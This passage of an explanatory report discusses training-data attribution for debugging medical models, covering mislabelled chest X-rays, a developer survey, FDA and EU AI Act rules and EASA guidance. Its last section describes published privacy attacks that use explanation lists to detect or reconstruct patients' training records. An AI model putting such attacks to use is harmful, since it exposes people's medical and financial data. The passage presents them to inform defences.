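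Suppose Patient C's pneumonia makes the engineer suspicious, and the engineer learns that clerks on the ward spent several months recording every serious infection as sepsis, which affected 60 records. To test reliably whether these errors raised the woman's predicted risk, the engineer corrects the records and trains several models with different seeds. Her predicted risk falls by 9 points on average. For comparison, the engineer trains models with 60 sepsis labels removed at random from other wards. If her predicted risk then falls by only 1 point, the ward's errors probably raised it. Finally, the engineer uses patients outside the training data to check that the corrected model gives fewer false alarms without missing more cases. If correcting the ward's records had hardly changed her predicted risk, the engineer would have dropped this explanation and tested another.

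### Wrong labels in chest X-rays

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, tried this kind of repair on ChestX-ray14, a public collection whose labels came from automatic text analysis of radiology reports. They used an existing network to extract features from 2,000 images, a tenth of them labelled as pneumonia. They then trained a logistic regression on the features and estimated each image's Data Shapley value, measuring performance by accuracy on 500 other images. These values describe an image's effect on the model's general performance, so they can't explain the prediction for any one patient.

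Three radiologists relabelled the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 chosen at random. By majority vote, 65 of the lowest-value images had wrong labels, compared with 20 of the random ones. At that rate, someone checking random images would have needed to look at about 325 to find 65 wrong labels. Of the 65 mislabelled images, 52 showed pneumonia but were labelled as not having it, and the other 13 were wrongly labelled as pneumonia.

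Tang and colleagues also removed images in order of value, retraining after every 1 per cent and testing on 610 further images. Removing the lowest-value images first raised accuracy and recall (the share of pneumonia cases found) but had less effect on precision (the share of positive predictions that were right). Removing the highest-value images first made the model worse. Removing images in order of their leave-one-out effects made little difference in either direction, much like removing them at random. A likely reason is that many images tie at zero, because accuracy on 500 images can only change in steps of 0.2 percentage points and removing one image in 2,000 will often change no prediction.

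The values also remained highly correlated when Tang and colleagues took the features from a different network, replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network, or changed the images used for validation and testing.

The measured improvement is less certain than the count of wrong labels, because the test labels came from the same unreliable collection. Tang and colleagues warn against trusting results from models evaluated on it. A wrong label also doesn't always get a low value, so an engineer who checks only the low-value images would miss some errors. Among the 100 highest-value images, 22 were wrongly labelled as pneumonia, and all 22 showed some other abnormality. Pneumonia cases were rare in the training set, so these images apparently still helped the model recognize a diseased lung.

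In 2025, Li and colleagues used self-influence to find most of the wrong labels they had planted in a much larger image collection.

Tracing an error starts from a wrong prediction instead of from the whole dataset. Yeh and colleagues used this approach to explain why a network confused antelopes with deer, and Nematov and colleagues used it to explain why a classifier confused fish with dogs. In both cases, the training examples suggested a pattern to look for in other photographs. A doctor deciding about one patient can't look for such a pattern, because it only becomes visible across many predictions.

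### What developers asked for

In their study of users' needs, Nguyen and colleagues found that people who only use a machine-learning system generally had little interest in its training data or no time to look into it. Seven of the ten people interviewed described data problems as a common cause of errors. They mentioned missing entries, wrong labels, measurements in the wrong units, outdated records, and differences between the training data and the cases the model is used on. None of the ten had heard of training-data attribution.

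For the survey, Nguyen and colleagues built a mock debugging tool and asked 31 developers to investigate two errors, one by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. Participants could choose whether the scores measured the effect of removing a training example, changing its label, or giving it ten times its normal weight. They could express the effect as a change in the loss or in a predicted probability, and view one to ten examples.

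Participants showed no significant preference for any kind of change or any measure. The information they wanted depended on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, someone who suspects a wrong label wants to know what correcting it would do, while someone who suspects that the model was trained on too few cases of some kind wants to know what adding more would do. The only significant preference was for seeing ten examples, which was the maximum, so some participants might have wanted more.

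The standard attribution score covers only removal, but the influence formula can be adapted to the other changes. Correcting a record z to z′ amounts to deleting z and adding z′, so the parameters move by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ̂) − ∇L(z′, θ̂)].

For the single-number model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10, the formula gives a change of ¼ × (−6 − 3) = −2.25 when the 10 is corrected to 1. The new value is 1.75, exactly what retraining gives. The formula is more accurate here than for deleting the 10 because a correction leaves this model's curvature unchanged.

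The effect of extra weight is much harder to estimate. Giving the 3 ten times its normal weight moves the model from 4 to 3.31, but the formula gives 1.75. That result is impossible, because extra weight on a 3 can't pull an average of 4 below 3. The formula fails here because it assumes a tiny change in weight.

Correcting data is also often better than deleting them in medicine. One health-care participant pointed out that deletion is not an option when data are hard to obtain. The survey shows what developers chose in imagined situations, but not whether the scores helped them fix anything.

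### The US guidance on clinical decision support

American law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in January 2026, sets out the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) current interpretation of these criteria but isn't legally binding. Hospitals may still use software that fails a criterion, but the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

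The fourth criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. One of its examples of software that remains a device is an alarm that analyses patient information to detect sepsis.

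The obstacle is the lack of time, so neither a list of former patients, however accurate or stable, nor a proof about the model would change the legal status of the sepsis screen.

The line between time-critical decisions and others is not always clear. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from a few standard measurements, but it does intend to enforce them for one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency moved its limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without clarifying which decisions count as time-critical.

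Suppose the hospital also has a model that suggests follow-up appointments, and doctors have days to consider its suggestions. The FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the training data and the validation results, as well as any gaps in the patient's record. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer discloses that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, but the software still fails the fourth criterion because doctors can't see which inputs it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables mattered most.

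A list of influential patients provides none of this information, so it would not be enough on a strict reading, though on a more generous one it could be part of what doctors review. In another FDA example, software for chronic lung disease shows how much a patient walks compared with people of similar age and disease severity, and this comparison is part of an acceptable explanation. Because the software picks those people for their similarity, the example supports showing comparable patients but gives little support to showing the ones with the highest influence scores.

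### Three articles of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, its training data. The article doesn't prescribe any method of explanation.

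A list of influential examples can't replace these instructions, which have to describe the system as a whole. The list could count as one of the features that help users interpret an output if the supplier explains what the scores mean. If the sepsis model is a neural network and the scores come from influence functions, the on-screen statement about what would happen without Patient A's record is wrong. On a strict reading, a list presented with that statement would make it harder to comply with Article 13, because it would lead the hospital to misinterpret the output.

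Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The list would contribute to oversight only if it helped the doctor recognize a false alarm in the time she has. No trial has shown that it would, and some trials with clinicians suggest that explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. The engineer's use of the list the next morning may improve the model, but it isn't oversight of the decision about the woman.

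Article 86 applies after a decision. A person significantly affected by the decision can ask the organization that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A family refused a bank loan could therefore use Article 86, but the woman on the ward probably couldn't unless the sepsis model counted as a triage system.

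"Main elements" most naturally means the family's own income, debts and payment history. A list of other borrowers would leave these out, so it wouldn't satisfy the article. The list might be relevant to the system's role if, for example, the bank had traced the refusal to a batch of wrongly recorded defaults. But describing that fault would be enough, without identifying any of the borrowers.

The duties on high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't obviously change its original date of 2 August 2026. Since the article presupposes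 a high-risk system, lawyers could still dispute whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

### Pilots, developers and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the two uses of explanation in the second issue of its *AI Concept Paper* (2024). It discusses "AI operational explainability" under human factors and "development & post-ops AI explainability" under AI assurance, the work of showing that a system performs as intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems*, an article in the trade magazine Electronics Era, describes operational explainability as the end user's perspective and development explainability as the software developer's. "Post-ops" means after operation, when investigators would examine an incident, so their needs come under the same heading as the developer's.

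In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The second point is a reason to give data-based explanations to developers and investigators, but it is not a reason to show them in the cockpit.

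Suppose a system warns a pilot of an unstable approach and lists three flights from its training data. The pilot can't examine those flights while landing, so the list would fail under almost any definition of an operational explanation. An investigator could later use the same flights to find a faulty sensor or a group of wrongly labelled approaches. The flights could then be part of the evidence, alongside retraining tests that confirm the fault affected the warning. They wouldn't be enough on their own, because EASA's assurance also includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and checks on whether the data are representative.

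These requirements are still developing. EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper in June and accepted comments on it until 12 August. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

### The privacy of the people on the list

Showing training records to explain a decision also reveals whose records the model learned from. In *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested how much an outsider could learn from lists of the most influential examples. One of their models predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They drew its training data, about 2,000 records at a time, from a collection covering 130 American hospitals.

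The simplest attack is to enter a known person's details and see whether that person's own record appears in the explanation. When the details came from a training record, that record was the most influential example in 34 per cent of cases and among the top five in 64 per cent. If the hospital's archive had held a record of the woman from an earlier stay with similar measurements, the sepsis screen might well have listed it as a reason for the alert.

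People whose records resembled few others were often more exposed. The top-five figure was 100 per cent for children under 10, but this is based on very few patients, as they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. Larger groups differed little, with 68 per cent for African American patients and 64 per cent for white patients.

An attacker can also try to reconstruct the training set by entering invented people and collecting the records shown. With random inputs, 1,000 attempts recovered only about 3 per cent of the hospital records, even with ten records shown each time. Realistic inputs worked much better. An attacker can recover still more by using each recovered record as the next input. With five records shown each time, 173 of the hospital records were linked so that an attacker who found any one could reach all the others. Another 711 were not shown for any other training record,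 so an attacker would probably never find them.

A later version of the work, *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), describes a stronger attack that recovered nearly all of a set of dog and fish photographs. The attack recovered only a small share of the hospital records, because it can't recover more records than the data have dimensions. For a sepsis model with 36 measurements, it could recover at most 36 of the 40,000 records, which would still be a serious breach for those patients.

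These attacks require many invented queries, so the hospital can prevent them by producing lists only for real patients on the ward. A member of staff could still recognize Patient A. The privacy risk is lower when only the engineer sees the list, because an engineer who maintains the model normally already has permission to work with the archive. The risk is highest when the explanation goes to someone outside the organization, as under Article 86, because the recipient could learn about other people's illnesses or debts.
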